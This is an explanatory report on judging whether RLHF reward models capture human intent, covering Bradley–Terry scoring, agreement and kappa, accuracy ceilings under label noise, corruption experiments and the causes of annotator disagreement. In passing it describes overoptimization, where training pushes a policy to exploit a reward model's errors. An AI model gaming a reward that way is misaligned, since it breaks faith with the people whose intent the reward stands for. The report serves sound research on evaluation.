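# Judging whether a reward model captures human intent when there is no ground truth

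## What does it mean for a reward model to capture intent, and why is it hard to check?

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output. Developers fit it to human judgments about which outputs are better, then use its scores to train the system, because people cannot grade every output that training produces. Researchers first applied this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to simulated robots and Atari games, and later to language models, the systems behind chat assistants. It suits qualities that people recognize but cannot write down as a formula, such as clarity in an explanation or tact in a letter.

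Checking whether a reward model's scores track what people want requires comparing them with some standard, but every available standard is itself a partial or indirect record of what people want.

### From comparisons to scores

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3, is a simple example of the pipeline. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the preference pairs in these rankings. A preference pair is two outputs for one prompt with a label marking which is better, so a ranking of four outputs gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36.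 Third, the researchers trained the policy (the AI system whose outputs the reward model scores) to get higher scores.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Almost everyone uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

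If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the labeled winners as probable as possible. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this is logistic regression on score differences. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The InstructGPT researchers had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the scores until the example answers written by contractors averaged 0.

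In the formula, a large gap between two scores means that people reliably choose one answer over the other, not that the choice matters a lot. In an example from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), evaluators always see a value of 1 in answers of type A. Answers of type B are worth 10, but evaluators notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise credit them with 0. Type A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it higher, even though evaluators give type B an average credit of 4.

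In the last step the policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm nudges the policy toward outputs that score well. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy's outputs become less likely under the model it started from:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy, π₀ the starting model, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is meant to limit overoptimization, which is raising a proxy's score so far that the quality it stood for stops improving or gets worse. It is included because the reward model has errors and training tends to push the policy toward them.

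Developers now get labels from experts, other AI systems and automatic checks as well as hired contractors. Some labels come from a fixed rule. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares legal answers on a ranked list of criteria, starting with whether the system was right to answer at all, and picks the answer that does better on the first criterion where the two differ. It discards ties, which leaves 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry step has changed much less, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the basis of the most common training objective.

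### Pairwise accuracy, agreement and kappa

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the reward model scores the labeled winner higher. A model that does this on 150 of 200 pairs has 75% accuracy, while random guessing would average 50%. Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are tested. In *DualEval* (2026), the same reward model picked the human-labeled winner on 87.5% of 120 math pairs and 74.2% of 376 general pairs, excluding pairs without a decisive winner.

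Raw agreement is the share of items on which two independent annotators (people who label outputs) give the same label, so it compares two people instead of a reward model and a person. If two annotators each judge 100 pairs and pick the same winner on 75, their agreement is 75%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an annotator who flipped a coin would match a colleague about half the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of two-way comparisons.

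Kappa removes the part of agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected if both annotators labeled at random while keeping their usual proportions of each label. For the two annotators above, if each picks the left-hand output half the time, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

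Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can be low even when annotators agree on most items. Suppose two annotators each call 90% of answers acceptable and agree on 86% of all the answers. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, so kappa is only (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. In *SpecEval* (2025), three annotators judged whether AI outputs complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and the kappas were low because most outputs did comply. A low kappa on lopsided data is therefore poor evidence that the annotators were careless.

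Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report all three measures on one dataset in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each of the 5,651 pairs. Raw agreement was 71.4%. Kappa, in a version for more than two annotators, was 0.428, almost exactly (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5. It was higher on law (0.503) than on the arts (0.348). The best automated scorer picked the experts' majority choice on 65.7% of the test pairs.

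All of these numbers compare people with people, or a model with people. None of them compares anyone with the truth.

### What an answer key would add

Take the question "What is 17 times 24?" An annotator may prefer a neatly laid out 398 to a terse 408, but anyone can redo the multiplication and overrule the label. If a reward model departs from the answer key on 25 questions out of 100, it made 25 mistakes. (Answer keys contain errors too, and the same procedure corrects them.)

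Suppose annotators pick the kinder of two condolence notes, and a reward model disagrees with their labels on 25 of 100 pairs. In each case, the model may have misjudged the notes, the annotator may have been tired or clicked the wrong button, or both notes may be kind and the annotator happens to like short ones. Accuracy counts all of these as errors by the model. Collecting more labels of the same kind can show which pairs people are split on, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and adds that two reasonable annotators may disagree. We lack a way to settle a disputed label other than asking for another label.

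When researchers know the true reward, as they do in some artificial environments, they can compare a learned reward model with it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes that people mostly build reward models because they don't know the true reward. Researchers usually train a policy on the reward model instead and ask people to rate the result. But human approval is then both the training signal and the test signal, so the test tends to miss errors that came from the training signal.

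Suppose annotators pick the right answer in 90 of 100 test pairs, but in the other 10 they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A reward model that has learned their preference for confident answers scores 100% on pairwise accuracy, while one that picks the right answer in every pair scores 90%, so the metric ranks the worse model first.

This problem is as old as the use of RLHF on language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported that its researchers agreed with the labelers they hired through a contractor on only 38% of sentiment judgments and 46% of summaries, where guessing would have given 25%. The paper called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, since a good result shows that the model fits those people's judgments but not whether the judgments capture what matters. Testing with new people helps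 a little. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labelers whose judgments were used in training. So the reward models had learned something the groups shared, but it could just as easily have been a shared mistake.

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Developers want a good policy, the reward model stands in for that goal, and accuracy on preference pairs stands in for the reward model's quality.

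### Six things "intent" can mean

"What people want" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six things that an AI system could follow, and these can differ even for small requests. Suppose a user has mentioned to an assistant that she has a ticket for a concert tomorrow, and then types, "Write a message telling my manager I'm ill tomorrow."

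| Reading of intent | The assistant does... | Answer it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | One line: she is ill and will not be in tomorrow |
| Expressed intentions | what she means by the request | A believable note in her usual tone, with an offer to hand over the morning's work |
| Revealed preferences | what her behavior shows she prefers | A long apology, because in the past she has always sent the longest draft |
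| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | A request for a personal day, which her contract allows and which she has forgotten |
| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for her | A message without a lie that could cost her the job |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | A truthful message that gives no reason |

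Suppose a preference pair consists of the believable sick note and the request for a personal day. The sick note is better if intent means instructions or expressed intentions, but the request is better if it means informed preferences, and has the stronger claim if it means interests or values. A reward model could therefore match the label under one reading and prefer the wrong response under another, even if its developers fitted it correctly.

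Gabriel moves down the list because each reading is meant to fix a defect in the one before it. Instructions taken literally go wrong in the way King Midas's wish did. Following intentions fixes that, but a person can intend something foolish or harmful, or be misinformed. A machine can observe behavior, but many different sets of preferences fit the same behavior, and people act on addictions, on spite, and on hopes that hardship has lowered. Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but the correction needs a standard that observation can't supply, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Well-being is easier to agree on, but theft may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. Values cover that case but raise the question of whose values count. Gabriel favors principles that combine several of these elements, with a fair process for choosing them.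 *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes narrowing it to the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to something else.

RLHF as developers practice it does not fit neatly into any one item on the list. Ouyang and colleagues aimed at the user's intentions, but they write that they achieved alignment with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves. They also changed the target, telling labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Labelers might well prefer the sick note under the first instruction but not under the second. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues,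 2024) simplifies the question differently by stipulating that the intent is the developer's, which would make the company's view of sick notes decisive.

Any of these choices can work if someone makes it beforehand. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that intentions are so flexible that people can reconstruct them after the fact and call almost any bad outcome unintended. He wants the target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time. It makes sense to do the same for reward models, because otherwise a developer who dislikes a result can always find a reading of intent under which the labels were wrong.

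### Evidence of intent, and what settles it

Annotators who label responses to other people's prompts have to guess what the writer wanted. The InstructGPT contractors had instructions to infer the intent of each prompt's writer and to skip prompts that were too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's reading of a prompt could differ from what the user meant. These labels are therefore evidence about intent, but they can be wrong even when every annotator agrees.

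Some studies can measure how accurate such guesses are, because the person being guessed about has also given an answer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels of the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own labels. With broad categories of emotion, annotators who were demographically similar to the writer identified, at the median, all the emotions the writer had reported, while other annotators identified half. On a measure that also penalizes wrongly added emotions, both groups scored 0.67 out of 1.

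In that comparison, the study uses the writer's own label as the correct answer, so it doesn't test how well the label predicts the writer's feelings. On some views, a user's intent is likewise whatever she would say she wanted after thinking it over, so that verdict is correct by definition.

A user's verdict on two answers may differ from their considered judgment. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, so they didn't have to guess at a stranger's purpose. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer "much" better and 59% where they had called it "slightly" better. Ten people is a small sample, but choices that change this often within three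 days look more like evidence of intent than like intent itself. On the pairs with a "much better" verdict, off-the-shelf reward models picked the user's choice 58.8% of the time on average.

The fact that would settle whether a reward model captures a user's intent also depends on what intent means. If it means her revealed preferences, what she did settles the question, and her later explanations don't change the answer. If it means her informed preferences, the answer depends on what she would choose under conditions that may never arise. This is why idealized judgment (what a person would judge with more time, information and deliberation) is a candidate standard. If intent means her interests, even her most careful verdict is only evidence, since people can be wrong about what is good for them.

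A reward model could be judged against raw human labels, labels from experts or from a second look, or statistical estimates of the correct label behind noisy ones. It could also be judged on tasks whose answers someone can verify with a key, a test or a proof checker, or in simulations where a large reward model stands in for human judgment. The remaining candidates for a standard are written guidelines and specifications, idealized judgment, and methods for judging outputs that people cannot evaluate unaided.

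## How high can a reward model score against labels that disagree?

Raw human labels are the easiest standard to use because developers already have them. Developers train the reward model on some of the preference pairs and measure its pairwise accuracy on the rest. When annotators disagree, no model can match all of their labels, and the highest accuracy that any model could reach against a given set of labels is called the ceiling. A score of 69% would be excellent if the ceiling were 70% but mediocre if it were 95%.

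A reward model can match annotators better than they match each other. Agreement between annotators is therefore not a ceiling on the model's score, though researchers often assume it is.

### Why a perfect model beats human agreement

Suppose every pair has one correct winner, each annotator picks it with probability q, and annotators make their mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement a is

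$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

and solving for q gives

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

A perfect model always picks the correct winner, so it matches a label exactly when the label is right. The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is therefore q, the probability that a label is right.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a good test case because many later experiments use it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) puts the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators at about 63%. Setting a to 0.63 gives a q of about 0.755, so a perfect model would match about 75.5% of the labels. This is higher than the agreement between two people because they disagree whenever exactly one of them makes a mistake, which happens on 37 pairs in 100, while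 a perfect model disagrees with a person only on the 24.5 pairs where that person makes a mistake.

The 63% is the agreement between two different groups, researchers and annotators, and the formula assumes they are equally accurate. If the researchers were right 85% of the time, 63% agreement would mean the annotators were right 69% of the time, and a reward model could score at most 69% against the annotators' labels.

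Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to test whether agreement between annotators limits a model's score. Two artificial annotators labeled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number attached to each item. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels was then tested on 100 new items. On average it scored 0.67 against the annotators' labels on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. The model had learned the tendency behind the labels without the randomness. It also scored higher than the annotators in many variants, including some where the annotators had different thresholds. It scored lower when it wasn't given a second number that strongly influenced the annotators. So agreement roughly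 predicts how well a model will do, but it doesn't set a limit.

A model can also agree with the average of real raters more closely than individual raters do. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers scored 900 AI responses, with about five workers on each. OpenAI's model o3 agreed with the workers' average score at an alpha of 0.583 (alpha is an agreement measure similar to kappa that handles numerical scores). Individual workers agreed with the average of the other workers at an alpha of 0.320.

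### When some pairs are harder than others

Annotators may nearly all prefer the same answer in one pair and split evenly on the next, so very different mixtures of easy and hard pairs can produce the same overall agreement.

For each pair, let d be the lead of the more popular answer: the share of annotators who would pick it minus the share who would pick the other. A 50–50 split has d = 0 and a unanimous choice has d = 1. Two annotators agree on the pair with probability (1 + d²)/2. A model that always picks the popular answer matches one label with probability (1 + d)/2, and no model can do better. Averaged over all pairs, agreement fixes the mean of d² at 2a − 1, but the ceiling depends on the mean of d. Because d lies between 0 and 1, its mean is at least the mean of d² and at most the square root of that mean. Therefore

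$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If two annotators agree on 63% of pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model can expect against one annotator's labels is between 63% and 75.5%. This ceiling is 75.5% if all pairs are equally hard. It is 63% if annotators are unanimous on 26% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 74%, because even a perfect model then matches only half the labels in the evenly split group, as a second annotator would. If half the pairs split 60–40 and the other half 85–15, agreement is still about 63%, but the ceiling is 72.5%.

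This is a ceiling on predicting labels, so a model that is right where most annotators are wrong scores below it.

Majority labels raise the ceiling only if the disagreement comes from mistakes. If all pairs are equally hard and each annotator is right with probability q = 0.755, the majority of three annotators is right 85% of the time and the majority of five about 90%. If annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the majority label on a split pair is random and the ceiling stays at 63%.

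The ceiling also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed on 61.65% of pairs. Those who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed on 69.00% of pairs for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. The table applies the formula to these figures and to others from earlier in the report.

| Labels | Agreement (lowest possible ceiling) | Highest possible ceiling |
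|---|---|---|
| One overall preference, *Safe RLHF* | 61.7% | 74.1% |
| HH-RLHF, as cited by Wu | 63% | 75.5% |
| Safety alone, *Safe RLHF* | 66.5% | 78.7% |
| Helpfulness alone, *Safe RLHF* | 69.0% | 80.8% |
| Research reports, Lv and colleagues | 71.4% | 82.7% |
| Summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 73% | 83.9% |

For HH-RLHF, the evidence suggests a maximum accuracy between 63% and 75.5%. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students relabel 720 pairs from the dataset, with two students labeling each pair and "no preference" as an option. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, picked opposite winners on 19%, and split between a preference and no preference on the remaining 22%. A forced choice on pairs like these last ones is often close to a coin flip, so the pairs are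 clearly not equally hard, and 75.5%, which assumes they are, is too high. But 63% looks too low, because a small reward model that Wu trained on HH-RLHF reached an accuracy of about 67%.

How hard a pair is to label also depends on how people are asked to judge it. The same students rated each answer on its own from 1 to 5, and the pairs they disagreed on most this way overlapped little with the pairs they disagreed on most when comparing answers directly.

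### From observed to true accuracy

With equally hard pairs, we can also run the calculation backwards. Say a reward model picks the correct winner with probability p. It matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its observed accuracy is o = pq + (1−p)(1−q), and

$$p = \frac{o + q - 1}{2q - 1}$$

A model that scores 69% against labels with q = 0.755 would have a true accuracy of 0.445/0.51, or about 87%. Noise also narrows the gaps between models, so two models 20 points apart in true accuracy would be only about 10 points apart on these labels.

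The estimate is sensitive to q. The same 69% would mean a true accuracy of 97.5% if q were 0.70, and about 82% if q were 0.80.

The most fragile assumption, though, is that the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes. A reward model tends to pick up the mistakes of the annotators it learns from. If 24.5 of 100 labels are wrong and the model matches 69 labels, including 12 of the wrong ones, then 57 of its matches are with correct labels. It is also right on the 12.5 pairs where it disagrees with a wrong label, so its true accuracy is 69.5%, instead of the 87% that independence would imply. Without the independence assumption, a 69% score is compatible with any true accuracy from 44.5%, if the model repeats all the annotators' mistakes, to 93.5%, if it repeats none.

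*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that accuracy against aggregated human labels can serve as a lower bound on accuracy against the true ones. The formula gives the same result for a model that is better than chance and errs independently of the labels. But a reward model that has learned its annotators' biases, such as a preference for long answers, could easily score higher on their labels than on the true ones.

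### Is 70% the limit on everyday tasks?

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, claim that even the best reward model cannot score above 70% on users' votes about creative and everyday requests. They took 10,794 votes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models, limited to requests of this kind for which technical accuracy doesn't matter. They then tested seven existing reward models on two held-out sets of these votes and on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly tests correctness. The models scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2 and averaged between 60.0% and 68.7% on the votes. The paper calls the vote results performance on DailyBench, though DailyBench is a separate list of 522 prompts. Jia and colleagues connect the 70% ceiling with earlier findings that people agree on 70–80% of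 preference labels.

Those agreement figures don't support a ceiling of 70%. If annotators agree 70% of the time, the ceiling is between 70% and 82%, and if they agree 80% of the time, it is between 80% and 89%. The ceiling would be 70% only if agreement were at the bottom of the cited range and annotators were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others.

Some of the evidence suggests that taste plays a large part. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. Jia and colleagues trained a model directly on the votes, and it reached only 64.6% on one test set and 62.3% on the other. They cite work in which neither more data nor larger models improved accuracy on subjective preferences, as one would expect near a ceiling.

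On the other hand, the seven models come from two developers and have at most 8 billion parameters, so they may well share blind spots. Their scores on the votes also varied, from 66.9% to 68.7% for the three models in Skywork's V2 series and from 60.0% to 62.3% for the other four. Noisy labels would also bring the models' scores closer together, even if all of them were well below the ceiling.

Jia and colleagues raised their reward model's accuracy to about 95% by giving it a list of criteria along with each pair of answers. This doesn't show that the ceiling can be broken, because the criteria depended on which answer had won. GPT-4o had seen both answers and written reasons for preferring each one. The reward model received the reasons for the winning answer, so it only had to recognize which answer they described.

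As the experiment suggests, a reward model's ceiling depends on what information the model has. A model with no information about a voter may do no better than chance at predicting their choice between a long answer and a short one, while a model that has seen the voter pick short answers all week may predict it easily. So 70% might be close to the limit for a model with no information about the user, but not a limit on predicting preferences in general. Finding out would require several votes on each of these pairs. LMArena's users cast one vote on each, so nobody knows how often people agree on them.

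### What happens when researchers corrupt the labels

Researchers can also study the effect of bad labels by adding more of them. Suppose 75.5% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and a researcher flips 30% of the labels at random. The share of labels favoring A drops to about 60%. A is still the majority choice, so a model with enough data still picks A and its accuracy doesn't change. But the gap between the two scores falls from 1.13 to 0.41, because the Bradley–Terry formula ties it to the share of labels favoring A.

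Shen, Sharma and Qin (*Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 2024) flipped labels in four public datasets, then trained reward models on the altered data, starting from four base models with up to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5. Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

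That is too generous to HH-RLHF, which had the worst result, 78.9% of peak accuracy. This measure makes weak models look better than they are, because random guessing already gets 50% accuracy. If the peak was about 67%, as in Wu's experiment, the model's accuracy was about 53%, barely better than guessing. Results were much better on LMArena's votes and UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by an AI system, where every base model reached at least 92% of peak accuracy.

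Wu ran a similar experiment on all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF with two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tracked the reward margin, which is the average score of the labeled winners minus that of the losers. The margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy moved much less:

| Labels swapped at random | Drop in DeBERTa's pairwise accuracy |
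|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Wu describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged", which is fair when 10% of the labels are swapped but not at 30%, where the model has lost about a quarter of its lead over guessing. Wu also estimates that 10–15% of the labels were wrong before any swapping. The starting noise was probably higher, because two groups making independent mistakes at that rate would agree on 75–82% of pairs instead of the observed 63%.

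A developer can offset a smaller margin by scaling up all the scores, so changes in the ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa changed its pick on 11% of the test pairs, but its accuracy fell by less than a point because the gains and losses nearly canceled out. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly wiped out the signal for both models, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Real annotators are more likely to make mistakes on close calls, so random swaps probably understate the damage.

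To test whether this affects a policy, Wu used best-of-n selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of n candidate answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, the corrupted reward models chose among them, and the uncorrupted model scored the chosen answers. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%, even though every corrupted model's own scores increased with n.

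That result is useful because it shows a steady decline at intermediate levels of corruption that a developer watching accuracy could miss. The extremes are unsurprising, since labels swapped half the time contain no information and the highest of 64 scores will exceed the highest of 8 even if the scores are random. However, Wu's grader had learned from the same HH-RLHF labels, so the test measures departure from that grader's judgments and not from what people want. Wu also didn't train a policy on the corrupted scores.

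Statistical tests can detect even 10% corruption, but they need several trained models or a known-clean one for comparison, and developers rarely have either.

### Scoring a model against each person's settled view

All the calculations above treat disagreement as noise around a correct answer, or measure how far it limits prediction. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead ask what proportion of people would agree with each yes-or-no decision a classifier makes, such as whether a comment is toxic.

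Their starting point is each annotator's primary label, meaning the one the person would give most often if asked about the same item many times. They estimate how often people depart from it by looking at items that the same person labeled twice. If people contradict themselves at rate r, and each label departs from the primary one with probability f, then r = 2f − 2f², so

$$f = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}$$

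This is the ceiling formula again, with a person's agreement with themselves in place of agreement between two people. Gordon and colleagues then remove the estimated slips from the label counts. For a comment that six people called toxic and four did not, with f at about 0.18, they estimate that people's settled opinions split roughly 65–35. A classifier that calls the comment toxic is then scored as agreeing with about 65% of people, rather than as fully correct for matching the majority.

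On a large set of online comments, a classifier that always predicts the majority label would score a perfect 1.0 on ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. After the adjustment, it scores 0.73. The adjustment lowers perfect accuracy to 62.6% for judging the credibility of news articles, but only to 91.1% for recognizing objects in images and 99.7% for telling apart the senses of a word. On the items where Gordon and colleagues had enough repeated labels to check, the adjustment moved accuracy only 27% of the way toward the value computed from people's real primary labels. The adjustment also assumes that people reject the label they give less often, when they might accept either.

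For reward models, this correction has the opposite effect from the earlier one. Treating disagreement as error raised a score from 69% to 87%, because many of the model's apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. Gordon and colleagues lower the score of a model that perfectly predicts the majority label, because the people who disagree with the majority hold stable views.

How often people contradict themselves gives some idea of how much disagreement is wavering and how much is a clash of settled tastes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged their own pairs again after three days and changed sides on 32% of them. If all the pairs were equally hard, each verdict had a 20% chance (f = 0.2) of going against the person's settled preference, so a model that always predicted that preference would match 80% of the verdicts. The ten people disagreed with themselves nearly as often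 as HH-RLHF's researchers and annotators disagreed with each other (37%). The two datasets are too different, and ten people too few, to show that most disagreement is wavering, but the comparison is reason to doubt that most of it is a clash of settled tastes.

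## When annotators disagree, is someone wrong?

Sometimes someone is wrong, but a split vote doesn't show whether anyone is. Two annotators may choose different responses because one missed an error, their tastes differ, they read the prompt differently, or one had no preference and clicked something to finish the task. A developer should correct a mistake, keep a difference of taste, rewrite an ambiguous prompt, and discard an answer with no preference behind it.

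### Four causes and a test for each

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects real cases of the first three causes. The example of an answer with no preference behind it comes from *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026).

| Cause | Example | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | An answer recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding primes, for a different problem in number theory, and some annotators don't notice | Add information by pointing out the error | The label changes |
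| Different tastes or values | Asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one AI system writes 356 words and another writes 53 | Repeat the item later | Each annotator makes the same choice again |
| Different readings | The prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer describes itself as a database and the other acts like one | Reword the prompt to allow only one reading | Annotators converge |
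| No preference | An annotator scores the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions | Repeat the item, or swap the order of the two answers | The label changes without a reason, or follows the position on the screen |

None of these tests is conclusive on its own. An annotator who believes a false claim will make the same choice every time, so a consistent label can still be wrong. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, repeating a question also doesn't reveal when annotators interpret the criterion differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent and still disagree. The natural remedy is to ask them for their reasons.

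### How much of the disagreement is taste?

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement between annotators in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of 10,000 pairs and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between a person's two scores as that person's preference. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about the winner, unless everyone saw at most a slight difference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

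Mistakes alone could produce that many split votes. If every pair had a correct winner and four annotators each independently chose the wrong response 12% of the time, they would still split on about 40% of pairs. Their kappa would be about 0.58, though, well above MultiPref's, so mistakes at that rate can't be the whole explanation. Finding the cause requires looking at the pairs themselves.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of them then independently coded 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

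| Class | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
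| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, invented or garbled content | 14% | 24% |

"Diverging Preferences" attributes most disagreement to individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Its table supports a large role for taste, since length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. But errors play a part in about one in seven diverging pairs in MultiPref and nearly one in four in HelpSteer2, and those figures probably understate mistakes. The error category covers faults in the answers that annotators missed or weighed differently. No category covers an annotator's own slip, which would look like a difference of taste.

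The causes assigned to the disagreements are also uncertain, because the three researchers who coded them disagreed fairly often (their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues think researchers have skipped checking whether labels are actually preferences before deciding how to combine them. They borrow the idea from survey research. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related, which suggested that many respondents had no settled opinion to report. People answer anyway, to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant.

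They sort labels into four types:

- A *non-attitude* is a response from someone who has no preference. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the person puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but may change with the wording, so developers should ask the question better.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the process, such as an annotator who didn't read the answer. Developers should fix the task or screen annotators.
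- A *genuine preference* is a real attitude, though it may be weakly formed. Developers should train on it and preserve differences between people.

To see how often each type occurs, the paper uses PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. In PRISM, it found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%) and were reasonably stable in the rest. The paper instead stresses that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can be true only if a few very consistent people supplied most of the pairs.

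In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, a chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model. The same person scored the answer 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

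These proportions cover only inconsistent scores, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The classification also depends on the coders' imagination, because they called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a preference someone might have about it. Unsurprisingly, all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk ended up in that category. An inconsistency caused by a misclick would look the same. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, but passing a check doesn't guarantee attention on every item.

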